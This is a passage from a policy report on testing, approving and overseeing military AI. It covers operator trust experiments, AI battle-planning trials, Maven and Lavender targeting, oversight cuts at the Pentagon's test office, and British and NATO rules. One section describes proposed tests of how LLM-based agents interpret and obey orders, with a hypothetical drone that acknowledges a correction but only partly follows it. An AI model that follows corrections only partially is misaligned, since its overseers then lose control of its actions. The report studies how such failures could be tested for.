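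Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to follow its advice. With other factors held constant, the predicted rate of switching on AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators more credulous, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

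The experiment is weaker evidence about trained crews. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

In their newer study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answer after 14 per cent of recommendations, and the civilians did so after 23 per cent. Another breakdown in the paper gives lower rates, 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, but a similar relative gap. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and that military education may help.

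The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, so they needed advice less. That probably explains only part of the gap in how often the two groups switched, because in the earlier study people who did well in practice switched only slightly less often. The two groups also took the test three years apart, during which AI tools became far more familiar.

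The most useful result for testers is that cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way. The description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good judgment, and in real life it usually would be, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Disciplined officers may therefore be especially vulnerable to an exaggerated test report, so a unit's briefing should include where the software failed as well as how much testing it had.

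Neither experiment could reproduce the complacency that builds up over months of using a system that is nearly always right, because the advice was wrong about half the time and the cadets typically finished in 12 minutes.

### AI-generated battle plans

The US Air Force has compared AI tools with human planners in DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. In the second, in 2025, teams had to choose the best available weapon for each target. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude said not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather.

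The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". In one case, 70 per cent of the software's recommendations were valid, and one change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. Developers had two weeks to build the tools, so the error rates are weak evidence of what a finished product could do.

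Planning tools can produce more plans than a person has time to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent 40 seconds on each solution would need 67 hours to check one tool's output. In practice, software would have to choose the few plans a commander sees, and testers would need to check how well it chooses.

In the third experiment, teams planned more complicated operations, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best AI tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

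The comparison favoured the software in several ways, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company that made the best tool had also cleaned the data and reworked the briefing documents so that its software could use them. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The 97 per cent figure is still impressive, but it comes from the best tool using well-prepared data, and a unit in the field might have a worse tool and messier data.

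The published results cover the plans in much more detail than the supervision. They do not include how often operators spotted a bad AI plan, which an evaluator would need to know before relying on human approval. Henley reports that operators' trust in the tools grew during the third experiment, but this is an improvement only if they came to trust the valid plans more than the invalid ones.

Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, also reports faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines at a later event. Researchers collected data on operators' workload at another later DASH event, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Publishing those data alongside error-detection rates could help show how many AI recommendations one person can check properly.

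### AI in current targeting

American forces already use AI to help choose targets, mainly through Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other military data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user picks a target that the AI has detected, compares the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and orders the strike, all in the same system. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in one US Army corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. But the smaller team also has far fewer people to notice a mistake.

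Kahn and colleagues also cite reports that Maven helped the United States attack thousands of targets quickly in its war with Iran. The Pentagon has separately announced an investigation into a strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. This does not establish that AI chose the school. To find out whether it did, investigators would need records of what the software recommended, what the operator saw and who made the decision.

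The targeting manual that US commanders revised in April 2026 anticipates a larger role for AI. NDTV quotes it as warning that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The manual also tells forces not to over-rely on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. But it doesn't supply the "unambiguous ethical guidelines" that it says AI-enhanced decisions require, and the Pentagon hasn't published the full text.

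The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", without specifying which decisions are critical. Software could do most of the selecting even when a human makes the final choice, for example by discarding 990 of 1,000 possible targets and leaving a commander to choose among the other ten.

Agent Network, the set of AI agents announced in June 2026, makes this testing more pressing. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the network will give commanders options "within seconds" and does not autonomously select or strike targets. Commanders using such a system can err by accepting a bad option or by missing something that no agent mentioned. The second kind of error is harder to test. Evaluators could design an exercise in which the agents leave out the correct answer,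 such as waiting for another reconnaissance flight, and count how many commanders think of it.

A defence intelligence official unconnected with the programme described monitoring every agent's performance across the department as a major challenge, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

### What is known about Lavender

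It is well established that Israel used Lavender in Gaza, but accounts differ on how carefully operators checked the names it recommended. Kahn and colleagues cite later reporting to argue that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before approving a strike.

Some criticism of Israel's Lavender targeting system may have focused on operators when it should have focused on the commanders who set the rules. An operator could spend ten minutes on each name and still approve many mistaken strikes if the rules accept weak evidence. An investigator would need to know what threshold commanders set, how long operators spent on each name, what share they rejected, and how many people a later check found Lavender had identified correctly. Israel's use of the system does not by itself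 show that any particular strike followed a Lavender recommendation.

### When there is no time to ask

Requiring human approval of every shot is impractical when a missile arrives in 20 seconds and the operator needs 40 seconds to review each shot.

Speed is a much weaker reason to shorten human review of planned strikes, because most of the time savings come before the approval. Suppose staff take 16 minutes to prepare a plan and a commander takes two minutes to review it. If AI cuts the preparation to eight seconds, the total falls from 18 minutes to just over two without shortening the review. Cutting the review to ten seconds would save less than two minutes more. That could matter if the target is a mobile missile launcher about to fire, but it would rarely matter if the target is a building.

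Where people really cannot approve each shot, commanders can set limits in advance on area, time and targets, as the ICRC recommends. A ship's crew might allow its defences to shoot down only incoming missiles, within 20 kilometres and for ten minutes. The crew can spend half an hour beforehand deciding on those limits, which may involve more judgment than hurriedly approving each shot during the attack.

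Testers can record the scene at the moment of each simulated attack and then ask the commander whether they would still have allowed it. This measures how often the facts change after the commander sets the limits. If commanders would have stopped 1 attack in 500 under a ten-minute permission but 1 in 20 under a two-hour one, the shorter limit prevents many attacks they would not have wanted. The results would probably be good for missile defence over open sea and poor for strikes on people in a town, where an individual decision about each target is much harder to replace.

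### Testing how AI agents interpret instructions

Limits and orders work only if the software interprets them as the commander intended. A conventional drone follows coordinates, but an agent built on a language model has to interpret ordinary sentences. An order to "keep the river crossing clear" could mean watching it and reporting, or attacking anyone who approaches.

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a test for this called Interpretive Alignment Testing:

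1. Operators write typical instructions and record exactly what each one means.
2. A team playing the enemy creates misleading surroundings, for example with false sensor data or planted intelligence.
3. The agent interprets the instructions in those surroundings.
4. Evaluators score the distance between the intended meaning and the agent's interpretation, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a complete mismatch.

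The agent's overall score is 1 minus the average distance. The agency that buys the system sets the minimum score for deployment.

Recording the intended meaning in advance prevents anyone from later redefining the order to fit what the agent did. But the average can hide a serious failure. An agent that interprets nine instructions perfectly and completely misreads the tenth scores 0.9, and so does one that is slightly off on all ten. If the misread instruction was "do not fire on the ferry", the first agent is much less safe. Sahoo takes the lowest of this score and five other measures of control, on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest part. The same principle should apply to individual instructions, at least those that restrict the use of force. Sahoo also doesn't specify how to measure the distance between two meanings, so different teams could give the same agent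 different scores.

A companion test measures how fully the agent obeys corrections, by dividing the change in its behaviour after a correction by the change the operator wanted. In Sahoo's hypothetical example, a commander tells a surveillance drone to ignore a false target. The drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere, so it scores 0.4. The pass marks are 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones. Those marks may be reasonable for redirecting a camera, but a drone must fully obey an order to stop an attack.

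Sahoo has not tried these tests on a real agent. A programme could start with a simpler version in which the agent restates each order in its own words before acting, and the operator confirms or corrects the restatement. Because a tired operator might also approve restatements without reading them, testers would slip in some wrong ones and count how many the operators catch.

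## Approving use, retesting updates and recording failures

After the flight tests and operator trials, officials have to decide whether units may use the weapon, and on what terms. Directive 3000.09's checklist for fielding covers only autonomous weapons that need senior review. For any weapon or decision aid that uses AI, the decision should rest on:

1. an operational test report from people outside the programme office, which describes the failures and identifies the software version;
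2. limits on targets, places, weather and flight time that match what the tests covered;
3. operators who have trained on that version and know its typical errors;
4. a monitoring plan that sets out which errors units will record and how many will stop the weapon's use;
5. a named person who can withdraw the approval.

Suppose a CCA's operational tests took place in daylight over open sea, with pilots choosing each target. A useful approval would let pilots use version 7 of the mission software in those conditions for six months. It would forbid night missions and flights near airline routes until testers had evaluated both.

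Failure records should go directly to the person who can withdraw approval. A programme manager is a poor choice for this role because a suspension would delay the manager's own programme. A front-line commander sees the danger sooner but may badly need the weapon at the time. One workable arrangement would let any unit commander stop using the weapon locally and let a senior safety officer ground the whole fleet. Resuming use should require new evidence and a second signature, since there will be strong pressure to resume.

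### When a change needs new tests

Directive 3000.09 requires further testing when a weapon is changed after its initial operational testing. Testers run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new version to confirm that its safety features still work. They must also use these tests to identify any new operating states and any changes in how the weapon moves between states. Testers then examine each new or revised state. If the transitions between states have changed, the whole system may need another operational test.

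An operating state is a condition in which the weapon behaves in a distinct way. A simple attack drone might have four: searching, tracking, waiting for approval and attacking. Suppose an update lets the drone go straight from tracking to attacking when the radio link fails. The drone still has four states, but the new transition skips the operator's approval. The update needs new tests, and officials may also have to reclassify the drone as autonomous.

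Learned software fits this scheme less well. Retraining can change which images make the drone start tracking without changing the diagram of its states, so a tester who looked only for new states would miss the change. A programme should therefore treat every retrained model as a new version, even if the supplier calls it a minor update.

Some changes that call for new tests happen outside the software.

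| Change | Least that testers should repeat |
|---|---|
| New layout on the operator's screen | Trials of whether operators notice errors and can stop an attack |
| Faster onboard computer | Timing checks, the stop order and regression tests |
| Retrained target recogniser | Recognition tests in every approved setting, then regression tests of the whole weapon |
| New camera | Recognition tests with the new camera's images |
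| Same software, new region | Recognition tests with local terrain, weather and civilian traffic |
| Same software, new enemy decoys | Tests against those decoys |

### A recogniser retrained for a new theatre

Suppose an army has approval for a drone that searches a small area of desert and attacks mobile rocket launchers that it finds by itself. The army now wants to use it in a wooded northern country in winter. The supplier retrains the recogniser on images of launchers and civilian vehicles in snow, and changes nothing else.

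| Part | What the army can reuse | What it must repeat or add |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead | Blast and safety data | Cold-weather checks, if earlier tests did not cover them |
| Flight controls | Most flight results and the simulator | Flights with ice and cold batteries |
| Stop order and time limit | The test procedures | The tests themselves, on the new version |
| Target recogniser | The test methods, and desert images the supplier has never seen | All the recognition tests |
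| Operators | Training on the controls | Training on the new version's errors |
| Legal review | The analysis of the warhead | The target profile, the risk to civilians and the conditions on use |

The drone selects its own targets, so it had to pass senior review before the army could field it. Its algorithm and surroundings have both changed since then, seemingly enough to require another review. The army also needs to rewrite the fielding approval, because the limits in it were based on desert tests.

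The most tempting mistake is to add old and new results together. Suppose the army requires the recogniser to mistake fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for launchers, and the retrained version makes no mistakes on 3,000 desert vehicles or on 300 vehicles in snow. Only the 300 snow trials resemble the new theatre, and they rule out only error rates above about 1 in 100 with 95 per cent confidence. The army therefore needs roughly 2,700 more trials without a mistake in northern conditions. Adding the desert trials would make the recogniser seem to meet the requirement already.

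Retraining can also make software worse at its original task. If the old version found 95 per cent of launchers in the desert and the new one finds 88, the army may want to keep both. Units would then need a reliable way to check before launch which version each drone is carrying.

While testing continues, the army could field the drone in a mode where operators select each launcher from live images. They would then have a chance to notice if the drone had mistaken a snow-covered timber lorry for a launcher. They might still accept a wrong suggestion, so this mode needs its own trials.

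### Recording failures in service

A useful record of an engagement includes the software version, the sensor data, the software's output, what the operator saw and did, and what the weapon hit. A proposed incident repository would need the same details.

Near misses are especially important to record because they are more common than disasters and easier to overlook. The YFQ-42A crash left wreckage for investigators to examine, but if software labels a friendly jet as hostile and the pilot refuses to fire, investigators won't learn of the error unless someone logs it.

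Units should agree beforehand how many errors would lead them to suspend a software mode. Suppose a CCA's software may mislabel at most 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft, and pilots meet 2,000 in a month. At the permitted rate, they would expect two wrong labels. The chance of six or more at that rate is less than 2 per cent, so units could suspend the mode at the sixth. They should suspend it immediately after a single attack on a friendly jet.

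Attack drones are harder to monitor because they destroy their own recorders. If a unit launches 100, receives a final image from 60 and finds that three of those 60 hit the wrong object, it might report an error rate of 5 per cent. But it doesn't know what the other 40 hit, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3 per cent, if all 40 hit the right target, to 43 per cent, if none did. Jamming may well have blocked many of the missing images, and it may also have made those drones more likely to go wrong.

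### The independent test office

In the United States, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the main independent judge of operational test results. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had jammed in Vietnam. By law, a major programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has reported on its operational tests.

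On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military ones. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He said the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year.

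The office had 126 authorised civilian posts at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Staffing has since partly recovered, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 45 civilian posts in January 2026. In the group that oversees air warfare, posts fell from 14 to 4 and then rose to 6.

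The office's oversight list also shrank, but by less, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left the list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Before the cuts, the office had about one authorised civilian post for every two programmes. Afterwards it had 45 posts for 173 programmes, or about one for every four.

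GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff said they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know well. One gap in expertise was electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that can cut a CCA off from its pilot. The end of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

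Programmes that take a fast route to fielding may escape this oversight. In February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual purchasing steps, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the armed forces could use such routes to avoid required tests. An evaluator should ask whether a programme is on the list and which route it is taking.

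The Pentagon's test office may face its deepest budget cut in fiscal 2027. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $348.7 million for operational test and evaluation in 2025 and $336.1 million enacted for 2026. The Pentagon has requested only $112.4 million for 2027, a cut of two-thirds. Its total budget for research, development and testing would rise that year from about $210 billion to $344 billion, so the test office's share would fall from 0.16% to about 0.03%. The document does not explain the cut.

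The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) released the critics' most detailed reply, a letter to Hegseth dated 12 August from Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats. They asked him to reverse the cuts and produce the analysis behind them. They also cited a fiscal 2026 law that requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the testing office to do its job. Their figure of an almost 80 per cent budget cut is what the 2025 reorganisation was supposed to achieve. Congress enacted only about 4 per cent less for 2026 than for 2025.

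Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*). GAO's evidence supports the concern about oversight better than the claim about faster fielding. As Military Times noted, GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts. This is only mildly reassuring, because a smaller office is less likely to find such a fault.

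In July 2026 the office took its annual reports off its public website. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That risk is real, but the law already lets the office put sensitive findings in a classified report as long as it also gives Congress an unclassified version. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* found that anyone with the direct link could still open many of the old reports.

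### The GAO study of AI projects

The survey of ten AI projects mentioned earlier comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. Ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command, each answered for one project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified operational risks, as a competent team should before fielding a system. The four who said their offices had identified none deserve at least as much attention. Four projects had requirements that did not match the responsible-AI tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because a team in that position can hardly have a working plan for recording failures.

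According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), GAO's survey was too small to represent the whole department. It ran from June to August 2025, before the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy called for faster adoption, although GAO updated the project summaries through March 2026. Nine of the ten organisations had at least begun to set up oversight bodies.

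The Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data or algorithms, and the Marine Corps said responsible-AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Both problems affect retesting; for example, a tester who cannot see what data a supplier added has little basis for deciding which old results still apply.

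GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a charter for its Responsible AI Working Council, setting out the council's duties and how often it must meet. It also recommended that the Pentagon address staffing in its Responsible AI Division, where only three of ten posts were filled in February. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the Pentagon's AI office was restructuring. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had implemented neither by 22 October, KJZZ reported. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on coordinating AI work and managing AI staff.

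Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI and operationally effective AI should be considered the same thing. He is largely right when it comes to testing, because a target-recognition system that mistakes lorries for launchers wastes munitions and endangers civilians.

### Project Agincourt and the new command

The Pentagon is building an organisation to buy and field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone work under one headquarters. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The project's leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if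 Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

The leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, also promised that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers, MeriTalk reported. They wrote that no system would be "declared ready on paper". That standard is sensible if someone independent designs the competitions and records the failures. However, the letter did not include a start date for operational testing.

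A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would create a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, and give it authority over operational testing. The National Law Review notes that the provision is only in the Senate's version and may not become law. It also says an existing task force for autonomous warfare is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment.

Testers who work close to the people who will use the weapons can test against current enemy tactics and report faults to engineers within days. The armed forces already test their own weapons, so a command that did so would be nothing new. The danger is that a command created to spread autonomous weapons quickly would also judge whether they were ready. If Congress grants the authority, it should make clear that DOT&E can still approve the command's test plans, see the raw data and report its own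 conclusions. These powers would be of little use if DOT&E had too few staff to review the plans and data.

### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on weapons that shoot down drones shows in more detail how the Pentagon wants to speed up approvals. It doesn't cover CCAs or change the rules for operating counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov, it tells the department to:

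- reuse test results and other documents when another service or agency has already cleared a system for the same threat;
- issue interim or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk;
- finish legal reviews of weapons within ten days of receiving the required information;
- avoid repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

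Much of this is reasonable. Four services gain little from each testing the same radio in the same conditions. The ten-day clock also gives programmes a reason to send lawyers complete test records, since it starts only when the required information arrives. But the same threat can appear in different surroundings. A gun that passed its tests on an empty desert range may face the same enemy drones at a base beside a busy airport, where errors would be far more dangerous.

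An interim approval should have an end date, specify which evidence is still missing and require units to collect it. Otherwise commanders may keep renewing the approval, and the later tests may never take place.

A corrected version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", as reported in Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). Making officials justify a refusal is fair, because people may be killed at a base without defences. They should have to justify an approval just as carefully, because an official who must sign an explanation only when refusing has a reason to approve doubtful cases.

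### Does delay cost lives?

The case for approving a weapon quickly is strongest when troops are already under attack. Suppose a three-month test of a counter-drone gun would leave a base exposed, and four people would die as a result. Suppose also that the gun may have a fault that would make it shoot down a friendly helicopter with 12 people on board, and that the test would certainly find the fault. Counting lives alone, the test is worth the delay only if the chance of the fault is above one in three. If the chance is one in ten, the test would save an average of 1.2 lives, but four people would die during the delay.

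The army would do better to field the gun immediately but forbid its use when friendly aircraft are nearby. This would keep most of the gun's protection and avoid most of the danger while testers looked for the fault. The argument from delay is therefore a much stronger case for quick approvals with tight limits than for skipping tests.

It is also weaker for the CCA, because the Air Force does not expect to have several hundred of the jets until the early 2030s, and testers can do much of their work while factories build them. Hegseth argued in a January speech, quoted by KJZZ, that the risks of moving too slowly with military AI outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Even if that is true of the race as a whole, it doesn't show that a particular test is too slow. Responsible Statecraft cites independent assessments that found operational testing did not unduly delay programmes or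 add to their costs.

### Can combat replace independent testing?

Test ranges cannot fully reproduce some conditions of combat, including an enemy who is trying to win. Armed forces in Ukraine already learn from battlefield use, and testers should not ignore this evidence. A month of heavy fighting could reveal decoys and kinds of jamming that nobody had thought to simulate.

Combat records are poor evidence about a weapon's errors. Crews report the targets they destroyed more reliably than the vehicles they misidentified, and after a strike behind enemy lines nobody may be able to check what was hit. Crews also tend to use a weapon where they trust it. If they fly a drone only on clear days, a year of successes doesn't show how well it works in fog. Good results may come from the weapon's software or from the enemy running out of air defences.

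Independent testers can vary one condition at a time and count every encounter, including those in which the weapon should not fire. In combat, an error can injure or kill civilians or friendly troops.

Combat data are most useful after a weapon has passed basic tests, when units use them to check predictions and decide when to retest. By contrast, the Army sent the M16 to Vietnam with known ammunition and jamming problems, and soldiers died with jammed rifles in their hands.

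## How Britain, NATO, Ukraine and China organise the checks

Other armed forces have to decide when a unit may use a weapon that relies on AI. Their systems can be compared by who approves the weapon, what evidence approval requires, what a human has to do, and what the public can see.

### Britain: named officers and risk ratings

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers nearly all British military AI, from personnel software to armed drones. It does not list permitted and forbidden weapons, because the ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system carries out its function rather than on the function itself.

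Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure every AI project there has proper checks. Each part's board must also send the ministry's second most senior civil servant a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. When a system passes from developers to a fighting unit, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.

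Who can give approval depends on an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Organisations can approve minor and moderate risks themselves. Major risks go to defence-wide bodies such as the committees that approve requirements and investments, and critical ones go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Weapons and "novel and contentious" uses get special attention. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable limits, the ministry must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

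The rating is based on the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose an uncrewed jet could shoot down an airliner, but assessors rate the risk as moderate because a pilot must approve every shot. If trials later show that pilots approve a quarter of the wrong targets they are shown, the rating was too low, and the people who should have made the decision may not have been consulted. A programme can therefore qualify for a lower level of approval by relying on a safeguard that nobody has tested. The American trigger for senior review is harder to influence in this way, because it depends on what the weapon can select and attack. An evaluator in Britain should also ask for the rating without safeguards and the test results for each safeguard.

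Britain's standard for the human role is "meaningful human control", which it defines more loosely than many campaigners do. People can exercise this control at any stage of a weapon's life, including when they design it, set its limits or plan a mission. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) gives the example of a fast air-defence system, which might need more autonomy than would be appropriate in a city. A British jet could therefore meet the standard without a pilot approving each shot, much as an American one could under the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". But JSP 936 requires an analysis of what humans and machines each do in every mode, to show that there is no gap in accountability.

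### The evidence Britain asks for

British military safety relies on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. For an uncrewed jet, one claim might be that it will not leave its test range. The argument might be that a simple monitor turns the jet back before it reaches the boundary. The evidence would include the monitor's design checks, simulator runs and flights in strong wind. A reviewer can challenge any part of the case, for instance by asking whether anyone tested the monitor with a failed position sensor. A safety case is more informative than a list of passed tests because it shows what each test was supposed to prove.

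JSP 936 adds requirements for AI. Teams must:

- define the conditions in which the software is meant to work, and test it across them, at their edges and for safe behaviour outside them;
- set performance targets and demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure;
- keep separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for an independent check by another team;
- test both old and new behaviour after an update, in case retraining has made the software forget something;
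- analyse any difference between the test environment and the real one, such as a different onboard computer.

The policy sets no sample sizes or error rates. Where AI replaces people or older software, it suggests that performing at least as well as before may be enough. If human crews misidentify 2 aircraft in 1,000, software that also misidentifies 2 in 1,000 could pass. Simpson and Müller would not accept that software if engineers could feasibly reduce its errors to 1 in 1,000.

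JSP 936 accepts that it may be impossible to explain a particular decision by machine-learning software, so it relies on testing to establish the overall risk. If testing leaves too much uncertainty, the ministry must not use AI for that job.

The Military Aviation Authority regulates the safety of British military flying. Its guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), covers AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. For a certified aircraft, the applicant should agree with the authority how to show that the AI is safe. For other drones, the level of scrutiny rises with the danger they pose to people. The authority recommends that early projects use models that stay fixed after training and surround them with conventionally built safety monitors, the run-time assurance approach used in the X-62A tests. Software that keeps adapting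 in flight would bring "significant certification challenges".

The authority also warns in its guidance that testing an AI system in every foreseeable condition is infeasible, and that testing cannot replace sound development.

However, the notice does not mention target selection. Like run-time assurance, it does not address whether a jet can tell an airliner from a bomber, which is a matter for the legal review and the JSP 936 process. The notice is also only guidance. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2014), a list last updated in August 2026, explains that such notices are not regulatory requirements.

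### The Lords report and the reply

On 1 December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, the most thorough parliamentary study of AI weapons in Britain. The committee found that the government had not yet put into practice its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible", and said Parliament should have a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*.

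At a UK parliamentary committee hearing, one participant warned that there were no clearly proven methods for testing less predictable systems, because the same test may give different results each time. The calculations earlier in this report allow for ordinary variation between runs of the same test, but not for software that changes after the trials end.

In its February 2024 reply, the government agreed that accountability cannot pass to a machine and that operators need proper training, but it refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. It feared that campaigners would use any definition as the starting point for a ban, which might cover even weapons whose autonomous functions were switched off.

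That is a real diplomatic concern, but a definition would also be useful inside the ministry. American officials have categories, though they can disagree about whether a jet belongs in one, as the cases of the split flight and the scattered tanks show. British officials have a risk rating, which depends more on judgement. The ministry could adopt working categories for its own approvals without proposing them for a treaty.

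The Lords also asked for thresholds that would trigger a new legal review when a weapon learns or changes. The government said only that a new review would be appropriate after "material changes". Programme offices must therefore still decide whether retraining a target recogniser counts as a material change. It should count, as the earlier example of the retrained launcher software showed.

The government did make a concession on openness by promising to publish the minutes of its AI ethics panel. Documents such as the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) are now public. Critics told Computer Weekly (*Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*) that the reply as a whole merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen.

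### How far British practice has got

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the first public account of the new officers' work, describes the ministry's responsible-AI work as at a "formative stage". Seventeen organisations had nominated an officer. All of their statements identified the shortage of suitably qualified people as a problem, which the ministry calls the most significant one. The officers do not test or certify systems, so an officer's signature shows that a process exists but is not evidence that a weapon works.

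The account names no weapon and gives no test result. It ends with a promise to act on "the report's recommendations", but the public version doesn't list them. Outsiders also cannot see how assessors reach a risk rating, because the toolkit in the second part of JSP 936 is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of ethics cards made with the ministry's research laboratory.

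The ministry admitted at the outset that JSP 936 was in many ways an "ideal end state", and told teams that could not yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. According to PulseAugur's summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow found eight areas of difficulty in applying it, including what counts as adequate evidence. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) reports that several factors limit both the supply of outside assurance services and the demand for them.

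The ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook with templates for "model cards", short records of what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that "system cards" do the same for the whole system in its setting. A tester could compare the two to spot a mismatch, such as an image-recognition model trained on summer scenes in a drone meant for the Norwegian winter.

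StormFighter, an uncrewed combat aircraft programme for the Royal Air Force, could be the hardest test of these rules so far. A defence minister announced it on 16 July 2026 (Jennings, 2026, *RAF launches StormFighter CCA effort to become ‘Europe's first sixth-generation air force'*). Parliament could ask now for the aircraft's risk rating, the name of the responsible officer and the level at which someone will approve its weapons.

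### NATO: shared principles, national approval

NATO does not approve its members' weapons. Its 2021 AI strategy committed them to six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability is the most useful to a tester because it includes the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The principles do not require a person to approve each shot.

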